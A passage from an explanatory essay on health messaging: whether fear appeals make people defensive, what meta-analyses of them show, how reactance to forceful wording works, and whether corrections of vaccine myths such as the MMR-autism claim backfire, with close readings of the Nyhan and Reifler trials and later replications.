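In families with Huntington's disease, one person's right to know can conflict with another's right not to. Suppose a man is at risk because his mother had the disease, and he has decided not to be tested. If his adult daughter is tested and learns that she inherited the gene from her grandmother, he must have it too. She has a strong claim to the information, especially if she is thinking of having children, but he may find it hard not to guess her result.

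We still know little about whether people who choose not to know are happier. Offer and colleagues had planned to combine the evidence on how avoidance affects well-being and mortality, but there were too few data. Many people who avoid information say that ignorance protects them, which is plausible, but there is much less evidence for this than for the finding that they avoid information.

People can also decline a test without becoming overoptimistic. A woman who does not want to know whether she carries the Huntington's gene can still accept that her chance is 50 percent, save more money and talk to her family about who would care for her. Others can respect her choice and still disagree with a man who has clear signs of the disease and insists that there is no chance he has it. Most of the untested people in the Huntington's study were also overoptimistic, though less so than he is,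 and this is likely to harm them more through the plans they make than through their refusal to be tested.

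## Do frightening messages make people more defensive?

In 1953, Janis and Feshbach tested dental hygiene lectures that differed in how frightening they were, and the most frightening lecture changed behavior least. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, they identified three defensive reactions when a message makes people anxious. People may avoid thinking about the topic, become hostile to the speaker and reject the arguments, or ward off the message by forgetting it, losing interest or playing down the threat.

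Some psychologists concluded that fear helps persuade people up to a point and then makes them defensive. Testing this requires at least three levels of fear within one experiment, because researchers may differ in what they call moderate. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) found 21 samples that met this condition. On average, the messages designed to be most frightening worked about as well as the moderate ones, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest difference in either direction. Most experiments of this kind never ask participants how afraid they are, so those messages may not have caused more fear than the moderate ones.

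### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

Feeling afraid does not determine what a person does next. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* describes a theory by Baumeister and colleagues in which fear works mainly as feedback. For example, a driver who frightens himself by passing another car on a bend learns not to do it again. He can learn this because he knows what to do differently.

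In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte made a similar condition central to her extended parallel process model. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* traces the model to two earlier theories. One distinguished controlling a danger from controlling one's fear of it, and the other was about how people think through a threat.

Suppose a smoker sees an advertisement about lung cancer. She first judges the threat, which depends on how bad the disease would be (its severity) and how likely she is to get it (her susceptibility). If she thinks the threat is trivial or doesn't apply to her, she has no reason to respond. If it frightens her, she then judges her efficacy, which depends on whether quitting would protect her (response efficacy) and whether she could manage to quit (self-efficacy). Dillard and colleagues edited their tanning video into four segments to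 match these four judgments.

If the smoker believes that quitting works and that she can do it, she starts thinking about how to quit. Witte called this danger control. If she thinks the damage is already done, or if she has failed to quit five times, she may see no way to remove the danger. She can still make herself feel better by changing the channel or deciding the advertisement exaggerates. This is fear control, and it includes the defensive reactions described earlier.

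Fear control is sometimes reasonable. People who refuse a test for Huntington's disease may have little to gain from the result except dread, and a smoker who could do nothing about her risk would be in much the same position. When a smoker is wrong to control her fear instead of her risk, it is usually because she underestimates what she can do about that risk.

The model predicts that the effect of a threat depends on efficacy. The following invented figures show the percentage of smokers who try to quit.

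| | Mild message | Frightening message |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers who think they can quit | 10% | 20% |
| Smokers who think they cannot | 10% | 8% |

Fear doubles the number of attempts in the top row and slightly reduces it in the bottom row. Statisticians call this difference in fear's effect an interaction. If fear had added ten percentage points in both rows, there would be no interaction, even if confident smokers tried to quit more often with either message. An average can hide the difference. With equal numbers of each kind of smoker, the frightening message raises attempts from 10 to 14 percent overall, and a researcher who did not measure efficacy would miss the people it discouraged.

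### Why the meta-analyses disagree

In a meta-analysis, Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results from 248 samples in 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. They included any experiment that compared a group shown a frightening message with a group shown a milder message or none, and that measured attitudes, intentions or behavior.

On average, the more frightening messages moved people in the intended direction, with an effect size (d) of 0.29. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. It means that the average person who sees the more frightening message scores higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group. The researchers also compared many kinds of messages, recommended behaviors and audiences, and found no condition in which fear appeals backfired on average.

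*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used much stricter rules, including only experiments that manipulated both threat and efficacy, tested every combination of the two, and measured behavior. Only six studies qualified. In these, threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high. A later meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), lists the 2013 paper's effect under high efficacy as 0.31. It lists the paper's overall effect of fear on behavior as only 0.11, which could easily be due to chance.

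| | Tannenbaum and colleagues | Peters and colleagues | Bigsby and Albarracín |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 248 samples | 6 studies | 158 group comparisons |
| What experiments had to vary | Fear | Threat and efficacy | Fear |
| Outcomes | Attitudes, intentions, behavior | Behavior | Intentions, behavior |
| Effect size | 0.29 overall | 0.31 when efficacy was high | 0.31 overall |

The results are less contradictory than they look, because the larger analyses mostly tested whether fear works on average, while the small one tested when it works. Tannenbaum and colleagues did examine efficacy indirectly, by having coders record whether each frightening message included a statement that the recommended action works or that people can carry it out. The average effect was 0.43 with such a statement and 0.21 without one.

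Nobody had randomly assigned these statements to studies, so the messages that included them may have differed in other ways. For example, fear appeals worked better when they recommended doing something once, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a lasting change, such as regular exercise. If researchers tend to include efficacy statements in messages about vaccines, the statements could seem to make messages more effective when the real reason is that the task is easier. The comparison groups are also a problem, because if one group reads a frightening leaflet about tetanus that explains how well the vaccine works, and the other group reads nothing, the explanation could produce the whole difference even if fear has no effect.

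The 0.21 seems to refute the claim that fear backfires without an efficacy statement, but most of the experiments did not lead people to believe they were helpless. People can believe they are able to act without being told so. For example, a driver who sees a gruesome advertisement about speeding already knows that he can slow down.

Some frightening messages did make people more defensive. In a study by Smalec and Klingle, people with bulimia received a message urging them to seek help. One version said, "It'll be easy, don't worry", and another said it would probably be pretty difficult. Tannenbaum and colleagues calculated the effect of threat separately at each level of efficacy for this and similar experiments, including those by Wong and Cappella on smoking, Ordoñana and colleagues on tetanus vaccination, and Wurtele and Maddux on exercise.

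| Recommended action | Effect of threat, efficacy low or not mentioned | Effect of threat, efficacy high | Participants at each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking help for bulimia | −0.60 | 1.40 | 22 |
| Quitting smoking | −0.01 | 0.81 | About 280 |
| Getting a tetanus vaccine | 0.59 | 0.52 | About 45 |
| Exercising | 1.42 | 1.22 | 40 |

The first two experiments fit Witte's prediction, but the last two do not. In most of the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues divided this way, threat had a larger effect when efficacy was high. The bulimia study is the most dramatic example, but it is tiny, and estimates from such small groups are often far too large.

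Bigsby and Albarracín examined two kinds of efficacy information separately. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they included information that the recommended action works and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people that they could carry out the action made almost no difference (0.29 with this information and 0.31 without). Perhaps people don't believe a stranger who says quitting is easy. However, two-thirds of the samples received no information about self-efficacy, and only one experiment, on exercise, varied the two kinds of information independently.

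They also looked at messages that cast doubt on the recommended action, such as a warning that people can catch HIV even when they use a condom. These messages should have made people more defensive than saying nothing would. But the average effect of fear was still positive, at 0.23, which is evidence against the strongest form of Witte's prediction. The result is not fully independent support for Tannenbaum and colleagues, because the two meta-analyses share an author and more than half of the earlier one's samples.

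The disagreement over fear appeals has continued. According to Moussaoui and colleagues, a 2018 paper by Kok and colleagues argued that fear appeals work only in very rare cases and drew at least seven published replies. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favors using fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American prevention group, considers them ineffective.

None of the three meta-analyses used defensiveness as an outcome. People can find fault with a warning and still follow it, so a positive effect on intentions does not show that they read it impartially. Tannenbaum and colleagues included Liberman and Chaiken's caffeine experiment, in which coffee drinkers were more critical of threatening evidence than other readers were. They list an effect of the threatening version on intentions of 0.35 for both groups. But both figures may come from a single combined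 result, and if so, they do not show that the groups responded equally.

### Being told what to do

A message that warns people about their health can also threaten their sense of freedom. "You must stop drinking now" and "You could consider drinking less" might follow the same description of liver disease, but the first leaves the reader less choice. People may react against this pressure (reactance) by ignoring the advice, or doing the opposite, to restore their sense of freedom.

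Ma, Ebesu and Dillard combined 35 experiments on personal health, with 10,658 participants, to test how this happens. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that they found evidence for each step. Messages with words such as "must" made people feel that their choices were being restricted. People who felt this way were angrier and had more negative thoughts about the message, and those with more anger and negative thoughts were less persuaded.

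The last link was fairly weak. Because the steps form a chain, the effect of forceful wording on persuasion through reactance should be weaker still. For example, if the three links had invented correlations of 0.4, 0.5 and −0.2, the effect would be 0.4 × 0.5 × −0.2 = −0.04. Wording could also affect persuasion in other ways, such as by making a message clearer.

The last link could also run in the other direction, with unwillingness to change causing reactance. Someone who has already decided to keep drinking may be annoyed by any advice to stop. This is hard to rule out because researchers can randomly assign a message's wording but not the anger people feel. Reactance also does not always mean that a message has failed. In the study by Cho and colleagues, smokers who resented cigarette warnings were slightly more likely to try to quit.

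Petrova suggests that repeated exposure to bossy messages could eventually create a "boomerang effect". That would be a backfire effect only if people who received the messages agreed with or followed the advice less than people who did not. A correlation between reactance and weaker persuasion cannot show this, since a message that annoys some readers may still be more persuasive than no message.

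The results varied widely between experiments, which tested only written messages. Adding more forceful features, such as exclamation points, did not reliably provoke a stronger reaction, so a writer cannot judge a leaflet by counting them. Still, replacing "must" with "could" is easy, and a writer can do it without hiding how dangerous something is.

### When fear provokes defensiveness

Frightening messages seem most likely to make people defensive when they see no effective way to protect themselves. The evidence for this is moderately good, because it includes experiments that manipulated efficacy. People may also resist these messages when protecting themselves would mean giving up something that matters to them, but the evidence for this is weaker.

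Tannenbaum and colleagues classified some messages as aimed at behavior that supports people's self-esteem, such as tanning to look better or smoking among committed smokers. When these messages mentioned death, their average effect was −0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.41 to 0.18). Other messages recommended something good for self-esteem or urged people to keep avoiding a habit. When those messages mentioned death, their average effect was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.67).

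The average effects of the two kinds of message differ by 0.50, with an interval from about 0.09 to 0.91, which is more than chance would readily explain. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded from the overlap between the two averages' intervals that the messages worked equally well, but intervals can overlap slightly even when chance does not readily explain the difference. This is one of many comparisons in the data, and messages that did not mention death showed no such pattern, so it is more a reason for further experiments than a firm finding.

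Individual studies show the same pattern. In a 1999 experiment by Keller, a frightening message weakened the intentions of people who did not use condoms (−0.68) and strengthened those of people who already did (0.66). In a 1966 experiment by Leventhal and Watts, the more frightening message made smokers, who had more reason to fear what they would find out, much less likely to take a recommended step to detect disease (−1.57). It had almost no effect on nonsmokers (−0.02). However, both experiments were small, and some striking negative results will occur by chance among 248 samples.

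Fear appeals should work well for vaccination, since it is a single effective step that most people can take. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behavior. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without frightening content and found no difference in how many got vaccinated. Efficacy may also depend on what people already believe about a vaccine. A parent who suspects that a vaccine causes autism does not see it as safe protection. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a 2014 trial in which pictures of sick children increased belief in that false link.

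## What happened when hesitant parents read a correction of the vaccine-autism claim?

Warning parents about measles may do little good if they think the vaccine causes autism, so health agencies also try to correct that belief. The belief dates from 1998, when the *Lancet* published a study claiming to link autism to the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine. The journal retracted the study in 2010. In the trial that tested pictures of sick children, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) also tested a correction of this claim. Their paper, *Effective messages in vaccine promotion*, reported that parents who read the correction were less likely to believe that vaccines cause autism, but that some of them also became less willing to vaccinate.

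### Five texts and three questions

Nyhan, a political scientist, had studied corrections of false political claims with Reifler. In one of their 2010 experiments, which Nyhan presents in *Why Facts and Science Don't Always Change People's Minds*, 64 percent of conservatives who saw a correction believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, compared with 32 percent of those who saw none. The researchers predicted that the vaccine correction would likewise strengthen belief in the false claim among the parents with the least favorable attitudes toward vaccines, and that it would weaken their intention to vaccinate.

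The researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of US parents twice in the summer of 2011. In the first survey, parents rated their agreement with eight statements about vaccines on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers divided the sample into thirds by each parent's average rating. They took the statements from an earlier survey by Freed, a physician on the team, and his colleagues. In that survey, 90 percent of parents agreed that vaccines are a good way to protect children from disease and 54 percent worried about serious adverse effects, so many parents held both views.

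About twelve days later, 1,759 of the parents took the second survey, and software randomly assigned each of them one of five texts. The wording is in the trial's *Online Appendix*. The correction came almost word for word from the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It explained that signs of autism may appear around the age when children get the vaccine, and described studies that had found no link, including one of more than 500,000 children. Three other texts were about measles, mumps and rubella. One listed symptoms and complications, one told the story of a baby with measles whose fever reached 106 degrees, and one showed pictures of children with the diseases. The control group read about the costs and benefits of bird feeding.

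Parents then rated how strongly they agreed that "some vaccines cause autism in healthy children" and how likely the MMR vaccine was to cause serious side effects. Finally, they rated how likely they would be to give the vaccine to another child if they had one.

The trial's results are odds ratios, which are the odds of an answer in one group divided by the odds of the same answer in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 45 percent of one group and 70 percent of another say they are very likely to vaccinate, the odds are 45 to 55 and 70 to 30, and the ratio is about 0.35. Each ratio in the table compares a message with the bird-feeding text, after adjusting for parents' earlier attitudes. A ratio below 1 means less belief, worry or willingness than in the bird-feeding group.

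| Message | Belief that some vaccines cause autism | Expected side effects of MMR | Intention to vaccinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Disease risks | 1.15 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Story of a sick baby | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.09 |
| Pictures of sick children | 1.47 | 1.18 | 1.29 |

Eight of these twelve results could easily be due to chance. The other four are the correction's effects on belief and intention, the story's effect on expected side effects, and the pictures' effect on belief.

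### Less belief and less willingness

The correction reduced the odds of stronger agreement with the autism claim by almost half. Among the third of parents with the least favorable attitudes toward vaccines, Nyhan and colleagues estimated from their model that 8.9 percent strongly agreed with the claim in the control group, compared with 5.1 percent after the correction. The prediction that these parents would believe the claim more was therefore wrong. The researchers found no sign that the effect on belief differed between the three attitude groups.

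The correction also reduced parents' odds of being more willing to vaccinate by about half. Nearly all of this decline came from the third of parents who viewed vaccines least favorably.

| Attitude before the trial | Average on the 5-point scale | Number of parents | Odds ratio for intention after the correction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least favorable | 3.0 | 678 | 0.36 | 0.20 to 0.64 |
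| Somewhat favorable | 3.8 | 529 | 1.12 | 0.36 to 3.52 |
| Most favorable | 4.4 | 544 | 2.98 | 0.48 to 18.36 |

Among the third of parents least favorable to vaccines, the predicted share who were very likely to vaccinate a future child was 70 percent in the control group and 45 percent after the correction. The correction backfired on these parents' intentions, though not on their beliefs. The size of the effect is uncertain because only about 135 parents in this third read each text. If the true share in the control group was 70 percent, the interval for the odds ratio would put the share after the correction between about 32 and 60 percent.

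The control group happened to include a larger share of parents with household incomes under $30,000 than the correction group (37 percent compared with 28 percent), but this probably does not explain the result. Among the parents least favorable toward vaccines, those who read about the diseases were about as willing to vaccinate as the control group, who read about birds, so the correction group was the unusual one. The researchers had also predicted the drop in intention to vaccinate, so they are less likely to have picked a chance result out of many comparisons.

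The evidence that only skeptical parents reacted this way is weaker. The odds ratio for the most favorable third of parents was 8.27 times the one for the least favorable third, but the confidence interval runs from 1.19 to 57.49, so the true difference could be very large or very small. The estimate is imprecise because nearly all of the most favorable parents already said they would vaccinate, which left few unwilling parents to count. If a message raised the willing share from 97 to 99 percent, the odds would triple even though only two parents in a hundred had changed their answer.

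The middle third had more room to change, but comparing it with the least favorable third is also inconclusive. The odds ratio was about three times as high in the middle third, but a rough calculation from the two published intervals puts the true ratio between the two odds ratios anywhere from 0.9 to 11. That range includes 1, which would mean that the correction affected both groups equally.

### Stories and pictures of sick children

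Two of the messages about disease made parents more worried about vaccines, although neither mentioned side effects or autism. Among the least favorable third, the share who thought the MMR vaccine was very likely to cause serious side effects was 13.8 percent after the story of the sick baby, compared with 7.7 percent in the control group. The share who strongly agreed that some vaccines cause autism was 12.6 percent after the pictures, up from 8.9 percent.

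Nyhan and colleagues called this "danger priming". After imagining one kind of harm to a child, a parent may find it easier to imagine others. The story might also have worried parents because the baby caught measles in a pediatrician's waiting room, and parents usually have to sit in one to get their child vaccinated.

The evidence about the story is fairly strong, since the confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 1.33 to 2.77 and the other two disease messages did not have the same effect. The interval for the pictures runs from 1.02 to 2.13, barely excluding 1, and the researchers could not distinguish the pictures' effect on belief from that of the other disease messages. In a trial with a dozen such comparisons, a result this marginal could easily be chance.

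The correction made parents doubt the autism claim but also lowered their intention to vaccinate. The pictures did not lower it, and the story did not change it, even though the story made parents expect more side effects. At least in the minutes after reading, parents' beliefs about the vaccine's dangers seem to have been only weakly related to how willing they said they were to use it.

### Who were the least favorable parents?

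Mother Jones' *Here Are 5 Infuriating Examples of Facts Making People Dumber* (2014) described the parents whose intentions fell as people "who already distrusted vaccines". That fits some of them, but the third of parents with the least favorable attitudes toward vaccines averaged 3.0, the exact middle of the scale. Of those in the control group, 70 percent said they were very likely to vaccinate another child. A parent who scored 3.0 might have no strong opinions, or might trust her doctor's advice but worry about side effects. Most firm opponents of vaccination were presumably in this third too, but the trial did not report on them separately.

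Some headlines went further, including one quoted in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*: "Trying To Convince Parents To Vaccinate Their Kids Just Makes The Problem Worse". *Key Insight* called such coverage a serious misinterpretation of the trial and pointed out that more than 90 percent of US children had been getting the MMR vaccine for over a decade. The headline was also wrong about the trial's other three messages, which were about disease and did not reduce parents' intention to vaccinate.

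Parents don't always do what they say they intend to do, and the question in this trial was hypothetical. About 40 percent of the parents were over 40, and many of them were probably not planning to have another child. Such parents can answer with their general opinion of vaccines without committing to anything. *Evaluating the Effects of Vaccine Messaging on Immunization Intentions and Behavior* (Clayton, Flynn and colleagues, 2021) later used health records and found that correcting myths had no measurable effect on Vermont parents' intentions or on whether their children got vaccinated.

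### Why would intention fall?

Nyhan and colleagues suggested that the parents defended their attitudes by thinking of other concerns. For example, a mother might accept that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism, then start thinking about fevers or how many shots babies get. This defensiveness would differ from that of the coffee drinkers, who criticized the evidence itself. It is closer to cognitive reappraisal, in which people accept a claim but change what it means for them.

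The trial did not measure what parents were thinking, and answers to the most relevant question do not support this explanation. If parents had thought of other dangers, they should have expected more side effects from the vaccine, but those who read the correction expected slightly fewer, if anything (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.57 to 1.15). They may have thought of objections unrelated to side effects, such as that measles is rare or that the government should leave the decision to parents. Asking parents to list their thoughts after reading would have helped to find out.

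The correction may also have given some parents new things to worry about. It mentioned thimerosal, a preservative in some vaccines, and an earlier study that claimed to have found measles virus in the intestines of children with autism. It said scientists had found no link in either case, but a parent who had heard only a vague rumor could have concluded that the controversy was bigger than she had thought. If she became more cautious for that reason, she would be responding to new information, even if mistakenly, without needing to defend anything. The answers about side effects count against this explanation too.

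Parents may also have resented being told what to do, since the correction began by stating that all children should be vaccinated. But all three disease messages contained the same sentence and did not reduce intention to vaccinate, so if parents felt pressured, something else in the correction must have caused it. In a radio interview about the trial, *When It Comes To Vaccines, Science Can Run Into A Brick Wall* (Vedantam, 2014), the reporter suggested that unwelcome facts can hurt a person's self-esteem even when the person accepts them. This seems most likely for parents who had already refused a vaccine, because the correction implies that they may have left a child unprotected for no reason. The first survey asked parents whether they had ever refused or delayed a vaccine, but the researchers did not report whether those parents responded differently.

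The results are group averages, so they do not show that any one parent gave up the autism claim and therefore became less willing to vaccinate. Some parents could have stopped believing the claim without changing their plans, while others could have ignored the evidence and become annoyed enough to give a lower rating for intention. The belief rating also covered "some vaccines", while the intention rating covered the MMR vaccine in particular.

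### The same split with the flu vaccine

Nyhan and Reifler found a similar result for another myth in *Does correcting myths about the flu vaccine work?* (2015). In October 2012, they surveyed 1,000 American adults, 43 percent of whom thought it at least somewhat accurate that the flu vaccine can give people the flu. Participants first rated their concern about serious side effects from vaccines in general. The researchers then randomly assigned them to read a correction of the myth, a message about the dangers of flu, or nothing. Both messages came from the CDC's website.

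The correction reduced belief in the myth from 39 to 27 percent among people with less concern about side effects, and it did not clearly change their intention to get vaccinated. The results were different for the quarter of the sample who were very or extremely concerned:

| People very or extremely concerned about side effects | No message | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the vaccine can give people the flu | 70% | 51% |
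| Were at least slightly likely to get vaccinated | 46% | 27% |

The warning about the dangers of flu had no clear effect on belief or intention in either group. Nyhan and Reifler argued that a desire to please the researchers did not explain the fall in intention, because participants with that desire would have said they were more likely to get vaccinated.

The evidence for the split is weaker than the percentages suggest. The concerned group had 226 people, or about 75 for each version of the survey. The confidence interval for the fall in their intention only just excludes zero, and the interval for the fall in their belief just includes it. The experiment does have an advantage over the autism trial, because the researchers measured only one attitude beforehand, concern about side effects, and so could not have tried several ways of dividing people and reported the one that showed an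 effect.

Nyhan and Reifler again inferred, without measuring it, that people had thought of other concerns. The wording of the correction suggests a simpler explanation. It said that the flu shot contains killed viruses and causes little more than a sore arm, but that the nasal spray contains live, weakened viruses and can cause reactions including a runny nose, headache, chills and a sore throat. Someone who worries about side effects might reasonably conclude that the vaccine does not cause the flu but can make her feel as though she has it. She could avoid most of those reactions by choosing the shot, so they are a poor reason to refuse vaccination altogether, but they could make her less enthusiastic about the vaccine even if she wasn't being defensive.

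The researchers also questioned whether myths cause people to hesitate. A woman who already dislikes vaccines may accept the claim about flu because it fits her opinion, and she will still dislike them after learning that the claim is false. This would explain why correcting a myth fails to make people more willing to vaccinate, but not why it would make them less willing.

Nyhan and Reifler cite an older example of the same pattern, a 1996 study by Meszaros and colleagues of the whooping cough vaccine. After reading accurate information about the vaccine, parents who had not vaccinated their children saw it as less dangerous but felt less inclined to use it.

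It is unclear whether the change in intention lasts. Nyhan and Reifler surveyed 822 of their participants again in November 2012 and found no clear difference in intention between concerned people who had read the correction and those who had read nothing. But 24 percent of participants who were extremely concerned about side effects had dropped out, compared with about 8 percent of those who were not at all concerned, and the researchers warned against drawing conclusions from the people who remained. The autism trial had no later survey, so its 25-point drop was measured only just after parents finished reading.

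## Do vaccine corrections usually backfire?

By 2016, some researchers regarded backfire as an established risk of correcting vaccine myths. *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, a review from that year, warned that refuting myths can backfire because of biases in human memory, and used the autism trial as one of its examples. The British Psychological Society was more cautious. It pointed out that the early experiments had used only CDC messages and had measured intentions instead of vaccinations, and it wanted to see whether anyone could replicate the findings.

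Haglin (2017) repeated Nyhan and Reifler's flu-vaccine experiment. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, list Haglin's study among several failures to find or replicate a backfire effect, along with Wood and Porter's experiments on false statements by American politicians. The Institute for Public Relations' *The elusive backfire effect* reports that corrections did not backfire in any of Wood and Porter's experiments, even when the politician belonged to the participant's own party.

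### Repeating a myth to refute it

Some psychologists expected corrections to backfire because of familiarity rather than defensiveness. People are more likely to believe a statement they have heard before, a tendency called the illusory truth effect. A leaflet explaining that vaccines do not cause autism has to mention the two together. A week later, a reader might find the link familiar but forget reading that it was false.

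The evidence that vaccine corrections usually backfire was thin. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) wrote in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* that the only clear demonstration came from an unpublished manuscript by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz. Half an hour after reading a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine, people in that study remembered many of the myths as facts, and their attitudes toward the vaccine had become more negative.

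Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala then tested a similar format in *Misinformation lingers in memory*. They randomly assigned 120 students in Edinburgh and Naples to four groups of 30. One group read a booklet that set ten vaccine myths beside ten facts, mostly in the World Health Organization's words. A second saw charts comparing the complications of measles, mumps and rubella with those of the vaccine, and a third saw pictures of sick children. The control group read advice on avoiding medical errors. Right afterward and again a week later, the students answered one question about autism, one about side effects and one about their intention to vaccinate a future child.

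At first, the students who had read the myths and facts did not differ clearly from the control group. After a week, they believed the autism claim more, by 0.8 points on a 5-point scale, and were less willing to vaccinate, by almost one point on a 6-point scale. Students who had seen the pictures expected more side effects than the control group did, by 0.67 points at first and 2.17 points a week later. The charts had no clear effect.

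The last of these differences is hard to believe. It is about 2.2 standard deviations, by a rough calculation from the published standard error, or more than seven times the average fear appeal effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues found. It would be surprising if three pictures changed people's beliefs that much, and even more surprising if most of the change came during a week when nobody was looking at them.

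The idea that vaccine corrections usually backfire also fits poorly with a 2015 experiment by Horne and colleagues, in which information about the risks of disease improved people's attitudes to vaccines. *Mistrust of the medical profession and higher disgust sensitivity* describes what seems to be the same experiment, saying that it recruited 315 adults online and tested an emotional appeal about the dangers of not vaccinating. But better attitudes do not guarantee stronger intentions to vaccinate, and the disease messages in the 2014 trial did not clearly change parents' intentions.

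The booklet was the more important test, because health agencies often use that format. Students rarely have to decide whether to vaccinate a child, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 60 Italian parents. They reported the results in Pluviano, Watt and colleagues (2019), *Parents’ beliefs in misinformation about vaccines are strengthened by pro-vaccine campaigns*. Half of the parents read the myths and facts, and the other half read the advice on medical errors. Their average answers were:

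| | Control, right after reading | Control, a week later | Myths and facts, right after reading | Myths and facts, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism (1 to 5) | 2.37 | 2.17 | 2.27 | 2.63 |
| Vaccine causes serious side effects (1 to 6) | 2.50 | 2.13 | 2.53 | 3.00 |
| Unwillingness to vaccinate (1 to 6) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.83 |

After a week, the parents who had read the booklet believed both false claims more than the control group did, but they were no less willing to vaccinate. The 2014 trial found the reverse pattern, with lower intention to vaccinate but no increase in false belief. People sometimes cite the two studies together as evidence that corrections backfire, but neither replicates the other.

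Parents in the control group, who had read nothing about vaccines, became less worried about them over the week, and this accounts for about two-fifths of the final difference between the groups in expected side effects. The parents who read the booklet were also about six years younger on average (32 compared with 38). In groups of this size, random assignment should produce such a gap less than once in a thousand times. Age does not obviously explain why beliefs changed within a week, but the gap is a reason to wonder how well the random assignment worked.

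### A replication with 380 adults

Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the student experiment with the same materials and 380 adults in the United Kingdom. They asked seven questions about each outcome instead of one, and measured some of the participants' beliefs before they read anything. They also added a group that saw the ten myths labeled as myths, without any facts. If repeating myths backfires, the effect should have been most likely to appear in this group, because these participants had only the label to remember against each myth.

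Compared with the control group, none of the messages increased false beliefs or changed participants' willingness to vaccinate, either right after reading or a week later. The myths and facts reduced belief in the autism claim and concern about side effects immediately after reading. Both were still lower than in the control group a week later, but the differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

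The researchers then looked for backfire effects where others had reported them. They found none among parents of young children, or among the third of participants with the most negative and personally important views of vaccines. In that third, the myths and facts still reduced concern about side effects right after reading. The researchers also found no backfire effect when they used only the three original questions.

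The replication is stronger evidence than the original because it had more than three times as many participants and better measures. It still had only about 75 people in each group, so it could have missed small effects. Its participants were also fairly favorable toward childhood vaccines. The original study, run in 2016, included Italian students, who may have been more skeptical. Italy made childhood vaccination compulsory the next year, after coverage dropped. Ecker and colleagues suggest that some of those students may have been defending their views of vaccines, in which case familiarity would not have caused the backfire. They think the original result could also have been a false positive.

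### How chance can look like backfire

When researchers ask people the same question twice, some will give a more worried answer the second time, whatever they have read in between. In the replication, 20 percent of the control group, who read about medical errors, became more worried about vaccines, compared with 5 percent of those who read the myths and facts. Counting the people whose beliefs got worse after a correction would therefore greatly exaggerate the harm it caused.

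Asking only one question makes this problem worse, because a person may answer it differently on another day without changing her mind. Averaging her answers to seven related questions would reduce this variation. In an earlier review of 31 studies of corrections, Swire-Thompson and two colleagues found that single questions made up half of the measures but accounted for 81 percent of the backfire effects. As far as Ecker and colleagues knew, every reported backfire effect involving vaccines came from a single question.

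Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested the connection directly in two experiments with 388 and 532 Americans. Participants rated their belief in 21 false claims on a scale from 0 to 10. The topics ranged from the causes of the gender pay gap to whether Marmite, a British yeast spread, consists mainly of meat. Some participants then read a short correction of each claim, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later.

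In the first experiment, belief in a given claim rose by at least two points in about 13 percent of people who had read its correction and 24 percent of those who had not. For each of the 21 claims, neither experiment found a significantly larger share of increases among people who had read the correction. Belief in the uncorrected claims rose slightly on average, probably because people had seen them before, but the corrections more than offset this effect of familiarity.

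The researchers also measured each claim's reliability, meaning how closely people's first and second answers matched without a correction. Belief increased after a correction most often for the least reliable claims. The correlations were −0.61 and −0.73, so differences in reliability could account for 37 and 53 percent of the variation between claims.

Claims that people considered personally important were no more likely than others to gain belief after a correction. In the second experiment, claims that people had believed less strongly at first were more likely to gain belief. If people were defending their convictions, their strongest beliefs should have been the most likely to grow. The pattern looks more like regression to the mean, in which unusually low answers tend to be followed by more typical ones. But people can consider a claim important without feeling threatened by its correction.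 For example, a person may think that the pay gap matters a great deal but have nothing to lose if she is wrong about its cause.

Unreliable questions cannot fully explain reports of backfire. Random assignment spreads careless answers across the groups, so these questions make comparisons less precise without favoring harm over benefit. They mislead mainly when samples are small and researchers can choose among many results to report.

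The student experiment tested three messages against a control group, using three questions in each of two surveys, which allowed 18 comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would look significantly harmful would be about 37 percent. The questions overlap, which lowers this figure. The researchers also adjusted for comparing several groups, and some of their results were too strong to be convincingly explained by this kind of luck.

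Analyzing subgroups adds comparisons and makes each one less precise. In a subgroup with a third of the participants, an effect must be about 1.7 times as large as in the full sample to reach statistical significance. Researchers who report only the significant subgroup effects will therefore tend to overstate their size. As far as Swire-Thompson and colleagues know, backfire attributed to people defending their worldview has appeared only in subgroups, and the kind of subgroup has varied between studies.

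These arguments weaken the 2014 result but don't refute it. Judging by the confidence interval for the least favorable third of parents, chance alone would produce such a result less than once in a thousand trials, and the researchers had predicted it. But the result rests on one question that parents answered once. The obvious way to settle this is to give the same correction to many similarly hesitant parents and ask them several questions about their intentions.

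### COVID-19 vaccines in ten countries

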